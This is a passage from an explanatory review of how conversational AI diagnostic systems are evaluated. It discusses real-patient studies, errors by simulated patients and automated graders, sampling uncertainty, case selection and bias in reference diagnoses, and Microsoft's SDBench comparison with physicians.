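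It is less clear which style of interview is best. The versions that asked standard questions scored 5.4 points higher than those that chose their own, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.235). Breda and colleagues call the two approaches comparable, although with about 200 conversations in each group, the results are compatible with anything from a 3-point disadvantage for the standard questions to a 14-point advantage. Developers who want a safe default have some reason to start with the standard questions that medical students learn.

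### Clinicians reading the same conversations

For each of the 517 conversations, two physicians each read the transcript and wrote a differential diagnosis. A third physician then ranked their lists and SymptomAI's without knowing the source of each list or the reported diagnosis. SymptomAI's list ranked first in over half of the cases, compared with the one-third expected by chance.

When the reviewing physicians could see the reported diagnosis, they also found SymptomAI's top-5 accuracy to be higher. The odds ratio was 2.56, which means that when only one of the two paired lists contained the diagnosis, it was SymptomAI's about 72% of the time. The ratio does not mean that SymptomAI was two and a half times as accurate, because it leaves out cases in which both lists or neither contained the diagnosis.

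SymptomAI's advantage was concentrated in the conversations that the physicians found difficult. It was significantly more accurate than the physicians when they felt neutral or unsure about their own list of diagnoses, and about equally accurate when they felt confident. SymptomAI may name plausible diseases more readily from a thin history, which helps a top-5 score.

None of the physicians could ask the user anything, so the result does not show that SymptomAI would diagnose better than a physician who conducted the interview.

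### A conversational agent in vertigo clinics

A program that can only converse is suited to diagnosing vertigo, because the timing and triggers of the attacks often distinguish one cause from another. In *Conversational Large Language Models for Vestibular Diagnosis in Outpatient Clinics*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first tested ten models on written histories, then had one of them, DeepSeek-R1, interview patients at five hospitals in China.

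| | Written histories | Clinic interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 227: 138 patient questionnaires and 89 histories invented by specialists | 176 patients |
| Information | About 30 fixed items, with no follow-up | Answers to the agent's own questions |
| Form of the diagnosis | A ranking of set options | The agent's own words |
| Reference diagnosis | The clinic's final diagnosis, or the one the specialist had in mind | The treating clinician's final diagnosis |
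| DeepSeek-R1's top-1 accuracy | 65.6% | 79.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1 did best on the written histories, each diagnosing 69.6% of cases correctly. No model was significantly better than the majority vote of five senior ear, nose and throat specialists, which was right in 63.9% of cases. Even specialists who treat vertigo often could not reach the right diagnosis from the questionnaires alone.

During the clinic phase, from March 25 to May 1, 2025, the hospitals invited consecutive patients with vertigo or dizziness. A nurse read the agent's questions to the patient verbatim from a tablet and typed in the answers. The agent asked one question at a time and could not ask about examination findings or test results. The median interview took 12 questions and nine minutes. The treating clinician, who did not see the agent's conclusion, then assessed the patient as usual, with any examination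 and tests needed.

The agent's diagnosis matched the clinician's in 140 of the 176 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 72.8% to 85.2%. Its accuracy depended heavily on the disorder:

| Disorder | Patients | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benign paroxysmal positional vertigo (brief attacks when the head moves) | 44 | 97.7 |
| Ménière disease (attacks with hearing loss or ringing in the ear) | 30 | 90.0 |
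| Vestibular migraine | 45 | 71.1 |
| Persistent postural-perceptual dizziness (a long-lasting unsteadiness) | 28 | 67.9 |
| All other diagnoses | 29 | 65.5 |

Some of the agent's apparent errors may be errors in the reference diagnosis, since vestibular migraine and persistent postural-perceptual dizziness have no confirmatory test. Lu and colleagues had another specialist rediagnose 40 patients from their complete records, ten from each of the four common disorders. This specialist agreed with the treating clinician in 35 cases (87.5%), including seven of the ten vestibular migraine cases, about the same as the agent's rate for that disorder. With the four disorders weighted equally, the agent averaged 82%, not far below the specialist, who could read the examination and test results.

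The researchers excluded 14 patients whose final diagnosis was only probable or undetermined, and another 16 because of session errors, such as entering two patients' conversations as one. Excluding the first 14 is reasonable if there was nothing to score against, but it probably removed difficult cases. If all 14 had counted as failures, accuracy would have been 73.7%.

In most of its errors, the agent confused one low-risk disorder with another. Two errors were more serious because the conditions needed prompt or specific treatment. The agent labelled a sudden hearing loss as Ménière disease and an abnormal opening in the inner ear as positional vertigo. It did not mistake any life-threatening cause for a harmless one, but Lu and colleagues caution that such causes were rare in these clinics, so the study was unlikely to reveal that mistake.

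### Comparing the two phases of the vertigo study

DeepSeek-R1 scored 14 points higher in the clinics than on the written histories. This looks like the opposite of the accuracy loss that occurs when a model must gather information itself, but Lu and colleagues reject the conclusion that conversation made the model more accurate, because the patients, the form of the answer and the reference diagnoses all differed. The written phase also differed from the static setting in the simulations, because its questionnaires contained only a history, with no examination findings or test results.

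The published counts don't support the idea that the agent was more accurate in the clinics because the patients there had an easier mix of disorders. Positional vertigo, which the agent almost always recognised, made up 37% of the written cases but only 25% of the clinic patients. If the agent had matched its clinic accuracy on each common disorder in the written set and had correctly diagnosed 65.5% of the rarer cases, it would have scored about 82% on that set instead of 65.6%. The written set included rare disorders that no clinic patient had, but the agent would have had to misdiagnose nearly all 62 of the rarer cases to lower its score that far.

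The answer format doesn't explain the difference either, since choosing from a list that always contains the right diagnosis should be easier than naming it unaided. Follow-up questions are a plausible reason for the better clinic result. A patient who ticks "dizzy for hours" on a form might tell an interviewer that each spell lasts a minute but recurs all morning, which would point to a different disorder.

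The nurses may also have helped. They left out filler words and self-corrections when they typed the answers, and although they had instructions not to interpret or summarise, nobody checked their entries against what the patients had said. Patients may also have given a nurse fuller answers than they would have typed into a tablet. To separate these effects, researchers would have to collect both a questionnaire and an interview from the same patients.

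### Why these results can look better than the simulations

GLM 5.3 Flash, the best interviewer among the seven models in Hx2Dx, diagnosed 54.4% of its simulated patients. With real patients, AMIE scored 90%, SymptomAI 78% and the vertigo agent 80%. Much of this difference comes from what the studies counted and whom they included, so it isn't strong evidence that simulations greatly underestimate what models can do with real people.

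The length of the answer list explains a large part of the difference between AMIE's and GLM's results. Hx2Dx accepts one diagnosis, while AMIE's 90% allows seven. With only the first diagnosis counted, AMIE's accuracy was 56%, almost the same as GLM's. A longer list can also include the right diagnosis without a good interview. Given six weeks of low back pain, a model could list strain, a slipped disc, arthritis, a fracture, infection, cancer and a kidney problem without asking any questions. For the constructed patient with spinal brucellosis, "spinal infection" in fifth place might well be graded as very close to the right diagnosis, even if the interview had not uncovered the sweats or the cheese.

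The illnesses were also more ordinary than those in the published hospital cases in Hx2Dx. Most people who book an urgent visit or open a symptom checker have something common, and a model that suggests common conditions first will often be right. In the vertigo clinics, four disorders accounted for 147 of the 176 patients. AMIE's cases were probably much easier than GLM's, so its similar top-1 accuracy is less impressive than it seems, although GLM could order tests and AMIE could not.

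Cooperative patients made these interviews easier than many in the earlier experiments. The Boston participants had volunteered, were comfortable enough with a computer to type out their history, and knew that a physician was watching. They were also younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients, more than half of whom were over 60. SymptomAI's users had chosen to open the app and describe their symptoms. Such patients have little reason to conceal or invent symptoms, the behaviours that most harmed diagnosis in MedDialBench. Because they had the illness themselves, they could also answer questions that no script had anticipated.

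Another difference is that Bean and colleagues scored what their participants concluded, while the three studies with real patients scored only the model's answer. The fairer comparison is therefore with how often the models in Bean and colleagues' study mentioned a relevant condition, which was in 66–73% of conversations. Researchers would need to measure separately what SymptomAI's users concluded from their five possible diagnoses and whether they acted sensibly on them.

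Finally, the reference diagnoses rested on different kinds of evidence. The diagnosis in a published hospital case usually follows extensive investigation. In Boston, more than half of the diagnoses had no supporting test. SymptomAI relied on what users remembered or understood of their doctor's opinion, and the clinicians in the vertigo study sometimes had only the history when a disorder had no confirmatory test. When a clinician diagnoses a patient mainly from the history, a model given the same history has a good chance of reaching the same diagnosis, even if it is wrong.

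Researchers could measure gathering loss in a clinic with existing material from the Boston study. The charts that the internists read after eight weeks are complete records of the same 98 patients. Researchers could remove the final diagnosis and every mention of it, then give the rest to the model that had conducted each interview. The gathering loss would be the difference between the model's score with the charts and its score from the interviews.

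## How far to trust simulated patients and automated graders

A model's score on an interactive test depends on the simulated patient and the grader as well as on the model itself. A fault in either can change the score even when the model's behavior stays the same. Anyone relying on the score therefore needs to know how large these errors are and whether they raise or lower it.

### Four errors of a simulated patient

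The constructed back-pain patient could go wrong in these ways:

| Error | Example | Usual effect on measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers too much | Asked when the pain began, the patient also mentions the sweats and the cheese | Too high |
| Withholds what the model asked for | Asked about night sweats, the patient says no, although the script includes them | Too low |
| Invents facts | The patient reports a fall that is not in the script | Too low, unless the invention happens to fit the disease |
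| Talks like a textbook | The patient describes "drenching nocturnal sweats" and "unpasteurised dairy" | Too high |

A simulated patient that volunteers information narrows the gap between good and bad interviewers, because both get the evidence without having to ask for it. Textbook language helps every model, because a patient who describes symptoms in medical terms has already done part of the interpretation.

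*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) lists volunteering information as one of the two most common problems with simulated psychiatric patients, along with too little variety between patients. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) calls volunteering a documented problem and designs its simulated psychiatric patients so that what they disclose depends on the question.

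### Measured error rates

*Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,094 turns from 21 interviews about respiratory complaints. GPT-4o played the patient, answering questions that medical students had asked in earlier practice interviews. Two expert reviewers found false or invented information in 2.8% of turns, missing information in 0.31% and needless repetition in 0.26%.

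If inventions occurred independently at a rate of 2.8% per turn, the chance of at least one in a 20-turn interview would be $1-0.972^{20}$, or about 43%. Most inventions probably do no harm, but a false denial of night sweats could determine the diagnosis. The reviewers had no category for simulated patients volunteering too much information, so the low error rates don't rule that out.

*A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) reports similar rates for simulated users of an antidepressant decision aid. For the worst-performing types of patient, a model acting as judge classed 1.0% of medical details as unsupported and 2.5% as inaccurate. The judge found 76 unsupported details while human annotators found 109, so the true rate of unsupported details is probably somewhat higher.

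A simulated patient's measured accuracy also depends on what counts as an error. Mohamed and colleagues chose their simulated patient by checking how often its answers followed a set of rules. One rule, like Liao and colleagues', requires the patient to deny any symptom that the record doesn't mention, so a simulated patient can pass this check while denying symptoms without any support from the record.

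### Comparisons with human patients

*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with people playing the same patients. Each model answered the questions from 21 recorded practice interviews, so the researchers could compare the replies turn by turn. The people averaged 12.9 words per reply. GPT-4o (11.8) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (13.2) were close to that, but Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36.0, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 41.3 and Mixtral-8x7B 89.7. Longer replies don't necessarily contain more facts, but they give a patient more room to volunteer them.

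All ten models also used fewer fillers and other interjections than the people did, and their replies stayed closer in meaning to the question. A doctor interviewing a real patient therefore has to notice when the patient has answered a different question.

These comparisons probably understate how much simulated patients differ from real ones, because resident doctors played the patients in the recordings. They knew the medical vocabulary and which details a doctor would want. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) gives some evidence that vagueness is part of what is missing. Three physicians compared a standard simulated patient with a vaguer one at the same point in 41 conversations. They preferred the vaguer reply in 19 cases (46.3%) and the standard one in 10 (24.4%), and rated the rest as comparable. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 14% of the time.

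Simulated patients can also be too similar to one another. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated and real answers to psychiatric questionnaires, matched by total score, and found that the answers differed even when the totals were the same. A benchmark's patients could likewise be realistic on average but include too few of the unusual cases that make diagnosis difficult.

### Test results written by a model

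Some benchmarks use a model to write missing test results. That model is often given the diagnosis, and the results it writes might reveal it. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, tested this using records of emergency admissions to a US hospital. They trained a statistical model to predict diagnoses from real laboratory results, then applied it to simulated ones. Giving the simulator the diagnosis raised the accuracy of these predictions by at most 1.4 percentage points.

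Simulated results were less informative than real ones. Results that general-purpose models wrote from a prompt kept only 16–32% of the diagnostic information on the main measure and 43–62% on another. Results from a simulator trained on hospital records kept 72% on the main measure.

Simulated laboratory results can make cases easier for a model to diagnose, even when they are less informative than real results. In 175 cases of diseases that laboratory tests usually settle, a diagnostic model's top-5 accuracy was 8.0 percentage points higher with simulated results than with real ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the simulator made patients too typical. Real patients sometimes have a normal result where their disease usually causes an abnormal one, and the simulator changed 61% of those normal results to the expected abnormality. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis of a small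 group, but it is a reason to have simulators report a missing result as "unavailable" rather than invent one when the aim is to estimate accuracy with real patients.

### Why realistic dialogue is not enough

The developers of *KlinikeBench* asked 30 clinicians to rate 50 unlabelled conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. Thirty-five involved the benchmark's simulated patients, and 15 were reference conversations adapted from patient records. The simulated patients scored higher on all three questions:

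| Quality | Simulated patients | Reference conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disclosure of the history | 3.69 | 3.43 |
| Appropriate emotion | 3.50 | 3.31 |
| Human-likeness | 3.76 | 3.45 |

This is good evidence that the dialogue is believable. It does not show that the simulated patients are more realistic than real ones, because there were only 15 reference conversations, and they were adaptations rather than recordings.

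A simulated patient can also sound believable while giving the wrong evidence. Suppose the model asks the back-pain patient about night sweats. "No, I sleep fine" and "yes, I wake up soaked" are equally natural replies, but only the second points to the infection. A clinician rating the dialogue can't tell which reply the real patient would have given. To know whether scores carry over to people, researchers have to give people and simulated patients the same cases and compare the results. When Bean and colleagues did this, the simulated users did better than the human participants, and their results did not predict which scenarios people would find hard.

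Researchers have made larger comparisons of this kind in customer service. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people replace the simulated customer in 165 tasks and kept the AI agent the same. The 31 simulators they tested were generally more cooperative than people, gave complete information earlier and objected less to the agent's mistakes, so the agent succeeded more often with simulated customers. Simulators built on more capable models were not reliably more lifelike.

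*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with real people, simulated customers made the agent look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from a simulated score won't correct it. The problem could be worse in medicine, because a customer usually knows the order number, while a patient may not know which details matter.

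### Changing the patient or the judge

If scores barely change when an evaluator replaces the simulated patient, the result at least doesn't depend on one simulator. Mohamed and colleagues had GPT-4o diagnose the same 100 cases with three models as the patient, and its accuracy was 30%, 31% and 29%. But Zhu and colleagues cite an audit called PULSE-CARE in which scores changed substantially with the simulator. Scores can also be similar because the simulators share a fault, such as talking too much.

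*KlinikeBench* checked more broadly how the choice of simulated patient affects results, using eight tested models and 50 tasks. GPT-5.4-mini was the default patient, and ten other models replaced it in turn. Across these patients, the strict success rate, which requires a complete assessment as well as the right diagnosis, ranged from 26% to 34% for GPT-6 Astra, 24% to 38% for Claude Opus 5, and 8% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5.

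The benchmark can separate strong models from weak ones but can't reliably identify the best. The broad order was fairly stable across simulated patients, and Claude Sonnet 5 and two Gemini Flash models took the bottom three places with every replacement patient, once in a tie. The leader changed from GPT-6 Astra with the default patient to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, tied, when Claude Haiku 4.5 played the patient, and to Grok 4.7 when GPT-5.5 did.

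The developers also replaced the judge, the model that decides whether the interviewer asked about each required topic. The new judges graded the same transcripts, so any change in the scores came from their decisions. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 30% with the original judge, 32% with GPT-5.4 and 20% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first when Gemini was the judge. Even rerunning the original judge on the same transcripts changed some models' scores by 2 to 4 points. The experiment did not test diagnostic grading, because that part of the score stayed fixed.

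### Strict and partial credit

Hx2Dx gives partial credit for naming only the right category of disease or mechanism, which changes every model's accuracy in conversation:

| Model | Fully correct only (%) | Partly correct included (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 36.6 | 54.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.7 | 50.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.6 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 19.2 | 38.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.7 | 23.6 |
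| Ministral 8B | 6.3 | 21.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.2 | 25.7 |

Partial credit adds 16 to 20 points to each model's score, so the four best models keep their order. The weak models gain far more in relative terms. GLM's score rises by about half, while Gemma's quadruples, moving it from last place to fifth. GLM is about six times as accurate as Gemma without partial credit, but only about twice as accurate with it.

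Ravenda and colleagues count partial answers because the reference diagnoses often name a particular organism or genetic variant, and because the right category can guide referral and further tests. This rule is sensible for a program that decides where to send a patient. A diagnosis of "spinal infection" would get the back-pain patient to the right specialist, but it isn't specific enough to choose antibiotics, so a product that recommends treatment needs to be judged by the strict score.

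In Hx2Dx, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite plays the patient, returns the test results and grades the answers. It is also one of the seven models tested. If it is wrong about a disease, it could give a misleading answer as the patient and then accept the wrong diagnosis as the grader. Ravenda and colleagues set its temperature to zero to make its output as repeatable as possible, but it could still make the same mistake every time.

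### Agreement between graders and clinicians

The simplest check on a grader is how often it agrees with a clinician, but raw agreement can mislead. Under the strict rule, Gemma was right in only 6.2% of cases. If those marks are correct, a grader that rejected every answer would agree with them 93.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The grader that rejects everything has a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

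The available kappa figures measure how closely a model agrees with people when judging the simulated patient's behaviour. *VeriSim* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 with human evaluators and found a kappa of 0.87 for whether the patient stayed true to the case and 0.77 for whether it showed the intended communication difficulties. Two human evaluators had reached 0.83 with each other on the communication difficulties. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, kappa was 0.70–0.71 between the judge and individual annotators and 0.73 between the annotators themselves. On details that the simulation had altered, kappa was only 0.24 between the judge and annotators and 0.30 between the annotators. Automated judges seem to do well on clear cases and poorly on those where people also disagree.

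An automated judge that recognises a patient's inconsistencies may still be poor at deciding whether two diagnoses match. Neither *KlinikeBench* nor Ravenda and colleagues report checking their judge against clinicians. Niu and colleagues had five medical experts review 120 automatically scored consultations, and the median satisfaction rating was above 4.2 out of 5 for every model and quality they examined. Satisfaction is weaker evidence than agreement with scores the experts assigned independently, because an expert can find a score reasonable even if they would have given a different one.

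A grader's mistakes can also distort comparisons between models. Let $p$ be a model's true accuracy, $u$ the share of right diagnoses that the grader accepts and $v$ the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The reported accuracy is

$$q=pu+(1-p)v.$$

Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would score 61%, and one with a true accuracy of 20% would score 27%. The better model's score would be off by only one point, but the gap between the two models would shrink from 40 points to 34. Evaluators could estimate the grader's two acceptance rates by having clinicians mark a random sample of answers without seeing the grader's decisions.

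### Sampling error and repeated runs

Even with a perfect patient and grader, a score from a limited number of tasks is uncertain. For a success rate $p$ on $n$ tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At a success rate of 30%, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points with 50 tasks and 5 points with all 333 tasks in *KlinikeBench*. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 2,000 tasks.

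This matters for the benchmark's experiment with step limits, which used 50 tasks. GPT-6 Astra's strict success rate was 28% (14 tasks) with the default limit, 34% (17) with 45 steps, 32% (16) with 60 and 36% (18) with no limit. These differences are too small to conclude that more steps help.

Every limit applied to the same tasks, so a paired test is the right way to compare them. Removing the limit gave Astra four more successes overall. Even if four tasks had improved and none had got worse, McNemar's test would give a p-value of $2\times 0.5^4$, or 12.5%, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. KlinikeBench's own interval for the change runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 20. Grok 4.7's rise of 28 points with 45 steps is much harder to attribute to chance, since its interval runs from 16 to 40. But its rate fell to 38% with 60 steps and 30% with no limit, so a higher limit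 did not steadily help it either.

A single run has another source of uncertainty, because both the model and the simulated patient can respond differently the next time. KlinikeBench happens to show how much this matters. Its experiments with step limits and with simulated patients each included a run with the default limit, patient and judge on 50 tasks:

| Model | Default run, step-limit experiment (%) | Default run, patient experiment (%) |
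|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 24 |
| Grok 4.7 | 22 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 8 |

Claude Opus 5 differed by 10 points and Claude Sonnet 5 by 12, more than Astra gained from unlimited steps. The paper does not explain these differences, so an unreported change in the set-up may have contributed.

In the patient experiment, these five models averaged 20.4% with the default patient and between 23% and 27% with each of the ten replacements. In the step-limit experiment, they averaged 24.8% with the same default patient, well within the range for the replacements. Without this second run, an evaluator could easily have mistaken an unusually low result for evidence that the default patient makes the test harder.

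Pairing results by task and repeating runs can make a comparison more precise. Suppose a model always passes 10 of 50 tasks, always fails 30, and has an even chance on each of the other 10, for an average of 30%. Treating two runs as if they used different tasks gives a margin of error of about 18 percentage points for the difference between them. Pairing the results by task cuts the margin to about 9 points because the 40 predictable tasks no longer add to it. Averaging five runs under each condition reduces it to about 4. That margin applies only to those 50 tasks, however, and repeating them can't show how the model would do on different patients.

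In KlinikeBench's main comparison, with a single run per task, Claude Opus 5 leads Opus 5.5 by only two tasks out of 333.

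## Case selection, reference diagnoses and physician comparisons

A score can be misleading if the cases differ from the patients the model will be used with or if the reference diagnoses are wrong, even when the simulated patient is realistic and the grader is accurate. Whether a model outperforms doctors also depends on which doctors took part and what help they were allowed to use.

### Rare diseases and routine complaints

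Accuracy on a benchmark is an average over its cases, so it changes with the mix of cases even when the model stays the same. In the benchmark by Long and colleagues, GPT-5 diagnosed 78% of examination-style cases in conversation but only 37% of rare diseases. At those rates, it would score 73.9% on a test with nine examination-style cases for every rare one, and 57.5% on a test with equal numbers of each.

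Infectious diseases and cancers make up 411 of the 1,000 published cases in Hx2Dx, far more than in an ordinary clinic. Ravenda and colleagues acknowledge that the journal selects cases for their educational value and that accuracy may differ in routine care. Common illnesses are usually easier to name, but a model tested only on difficult cases is never marked down for suspecting a serious disease in someone who doesn't have one. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) used cases from the same journal and included no healthy patients or harmless conditions, so it could not measure false alarms. A model that suspected infection in everyone with a sore back would do well on the brucellosis case but send many people with strains for unnecessary blood cultures.

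Ravenda and colleagues excluded patients who could not speak, which removed some of the sickest people and every case that depends on a relative's account. Nori and colleagues could include a newborn with low blood sugar because a program, rather than a simulated patient, answers questions from the case file. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can take a history from a worried parent.

In studies with real people, some participants drop out before researchers can score anything. About 40,000 Fitbit users enrolled in the SymptomAI study, and 13,917 completed a conversation. Some of the others may have given up on a poor interview, though many may have had no symptoms to discuss.

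### Removing the cases that no model solved

Luo and colleagues started MedDialBench with 107 cases. Each of the five models interviewed a cooperative patient once per case, and the researchers kept the 85 cases that at least one model diagnosed correctly. They explain that the other 22 required a physical examination or imaging, which the models could not request.

All five models had failed on every case that the researchers removed. Removing these cases therefore reduces the number of cases in the denominator without changing the number of correct diagnoses:

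| Model | Correct diagnoses | Accuracy on 85 cases (%) | Accuracy on 107 cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77 | 90.6 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70 | 82.4 | 65.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66 | 77.6 | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63 | 74.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 59 | 69.4 | 55.1 |
| Average | 67 | 78.8 | 62.6 |

The last column is exact if the published scores come from the same interviews the researchers used to select the cases. The selection multiplies every score by 107/85, or about 1.26. It leaves the ranking unchanged but widens the gap between Gemini and Qwen from 16.8 to 21.2 percentage points.

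The selection suits the purpose of MedDialBench, because a case that no model can solve with a cooperative patient can't show how much a difficult patient lowers accuracy. Estimating how often these models can diagnose a patient by conversation alone requires the lower figures, because some real patients need a scan.

Selecting cases by success can also exaggerate later losses of accuracy. Suppose each of the five models has an independent 10% chance of solving a case. The chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.9^5$, or 41%. If the case is kept only when at least one model solves it, the models' expected accuracy on it is 0.10/0.41, or 24%, in the selection run but only 10% in a new run. The researchers could mistake this fall for an effect of the patient's behaviour. The distortion was probably small in MedDialBench, because average accuracy did not fall when the patient answered vaguely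 or spoke incoherently. A second run with the cooperative patient would have measured the distortion.

### Cases that a model may have seen in training

The cases in Hx2Dx span more than three decades, so some were probably in the models' training data. Ravenda and colleagues argue that the conversational format offers some protection against this, because the model never receives the full text of the case during the interview. A model could still recognise a famous case from one unusual answer.

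Companies also disagree about how much training exposure has affected medical scores. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes a comparison in *Nature Medicine* in which general models outperformed specialist medical tools on popular benchmarks. OpenEvidence, which makes one of the specialist tools, replied that the general models had already encountered benchmark questions. It also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest and called for a retraction, according to JMIR, a publisher of digital health research. OpenEvidence has its own commercial interest in the outcome. Testing the same models on cases published after their training ended would be more informative about the effect of exposure than either side's argument.

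### Two ways to score against a biased diagnosis

A reference diagnosis can be wrong. Breda and colleagues cite an estimate that 10–15% of clinical encounters result in a diagnostic error. If 12% of the reference diagnoses in a study were wrong, a model that was always right would score 88%, while one that matched every reference diagnosis, including the wrong ones, would score 100%.

*Incorporation bias* occurs when a system's output influences the diagnosis that researchers use to score it. Suppose a chatbot suggests muscle strain for the patient with spinal brucellosis, and a busy doctor enters that in the chart. The chatbot's wrong answer then counts as correct. If the chatbot had suggested an infection and the doctor had ordered a blood culture that grew *Brucella*, the suggestion would also have influenced the reference diagnosis, but it would rightly count as correct. The problem is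 diagnoses that a doctor adopts from the system without independent evidence.

*Verification bias* occurs when only some patients receive a firm diagnosis and those patients differ from the rest. Suppose that of 100 people with back pain, 95 have a strain and five have a spinal infection, but doctors order the necessary tests for only two of the five. The charts record the other three as strains. A chatbot that diagnoses strain in everyone is right for 95 patients but scores 98% when graded against the charts.

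### Reference diagnoses in the Boston clinic

The Boston study of AMIE was open to both biases. Brodeur and colleagues sent AMIE's list of possible diagnoses to the clinicians before the visits. AMIE also showed patients the list, so they could have mentioned it to clinicians who had not opened the transcript. The physicians supervising the chats warned that clinicians might anchor on the AI's suggestions.

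Three internists decided on the final diagnoses without seeing AMIE's output, and they could draw on later records. Two of them later graded AMIE's lists, first separately and then by discussing their disagreements. AMIE's lists could not change the reference diagnoses at that stage, but the graders knew the lists were AMIE's and could have been generous in judging an entry "very close".

The internists did not see AMIE's output, but it could already have influenced the diagnoses in the chart, and the internists could not have identified the ones that came from AMIE. The 46 diagnoses with a confirming test are less vulnerable to this bias, because a laboratory result doesn't depend on what the clinician has read. AMIE was not significantly more accurate for the 52 patients without such a test than for the 46 with one, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect. If incorporation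 bias had produced five of AMIE's 88 matches, its true accuracy would have been 85%, not 90%.

A larger study could measure this bias by withholding AMIE's list from both patient and clinician in a random half of visits until the clinician had recorded a diagnosis. The vertigo study in China took the simpler precaution of hiding the agent's conclusion from the treating clinician.

### Diagnoses that users report themselves

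Breda and colleagues had less control over their reference diagnoses, because SymptomAI's users reported them. In their detailed procedure, users were first asked about a doctor's diagnosis after the chat, when they had already seen SymptomAI's suggestions. Users who only vaguely remembered an earlier appointment could have reported the suggestion that sounded most familiar, and those who saw a doctor afterwards could have brought the list to the appointment.

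The researchers discarded unusable reports, such as "yes, I was diagnosed". For each case in the clinical review, physicians judged whether the reported diagnosis fitted the conversation. The researchers also checked whether the 1,228 users with a reported diagnosis resembled the full group. Differences in age and weight were small, but women made up 77% of those with a diagnosis and 68% of all users. A statistical model predicted who would report a diagnosis only slightly better than chance (an area under the curve of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

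These checks make a badly skewed sample less likely, but they can't show that the illnesses were equally easy to diagnose. For example, someone whose cough went away may have no diagnosis to report, unlike someone with a positive flu test. For most users, SymptomAI's own diagnosis was the only one available for comparing illnesses.

Another filter could have hidden poor interviewing. The researchers excluded conversations in which the user typed fewer than ten words, and those that Gemini judged to contain too little information for any medical assessment. Some of these may have contained too little because the agent asked too little, and a test of interviewing should count those as failures, although excluding them makes sense when testing diagnosis from a given conversation. The filter may also have made the user-led version look better than it was, since that version probably produced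 more of these conversations.

### Microsoft's comparison with physicians

Published hospital cases avoid incorporation bias because the treating team made the diagnosis before any model saw the case. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft used such cases for the best-known comparison between physicians and AI systems that gather their own evidence. Their benchmark, SDBench, contains 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. A physician or AI system reads two or three sentences about the patient, asks questions and orders tests, then commits to one diagnosis.

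A language model called the *gatekeeper* has the full case file and returns only the findings that a question or test would produce. It rejects vague requests, so participants must name a particular blood test rather than ask for "blood work". In early trials, it returned "not available" when the original clinicians had not done a test, but participants could infer from this that they were on the wrong track. The researchers therefore had it invent results consistent with the case. Physicians reviewed 508 replies and flagged eight as potentially problematic, none of which revealed the diagnosis. This makes obvious leaks unlikely, but the invented results could still fit the disease too neatly, as Zhu and colleagues found with simulated laboratory results.

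OpenAI's o3 model graded the answers and accepted a diagnosis only if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the reference diagnosis. Its grades agreed well with physicians' grades on a sample of 112 answers, with a kappa of 0.70 for diagnoses made by the AI system and 0.87 for those made by physicians.

SDBench also adds up the cost of each investigation. Test prices come from a large US health system's 2023 price list. Each series of questions counts as one $300 visit, which ends when the participant orders a test. The total cost shows whether a system reaches high accuracy by ordering tests indiscriminately.

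Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors, who between them rank the possible diagnoses, choose tests, look for evidence against the leading diagnosis, object to poor-value tests and check the panel's work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 suspected antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and gave the wrong diagnosis, at a total cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

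For the human comparison, the researchers recruited 21 physicians from the United States and the United Kingdom, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. All used the same gatekeeper through a text chat. On average, they spent 11.8 minutes on each case, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests.

| Participant | Accuracy (%) | Average cost per case |
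|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9 | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3 | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6 | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9 | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9 | $4,735 |
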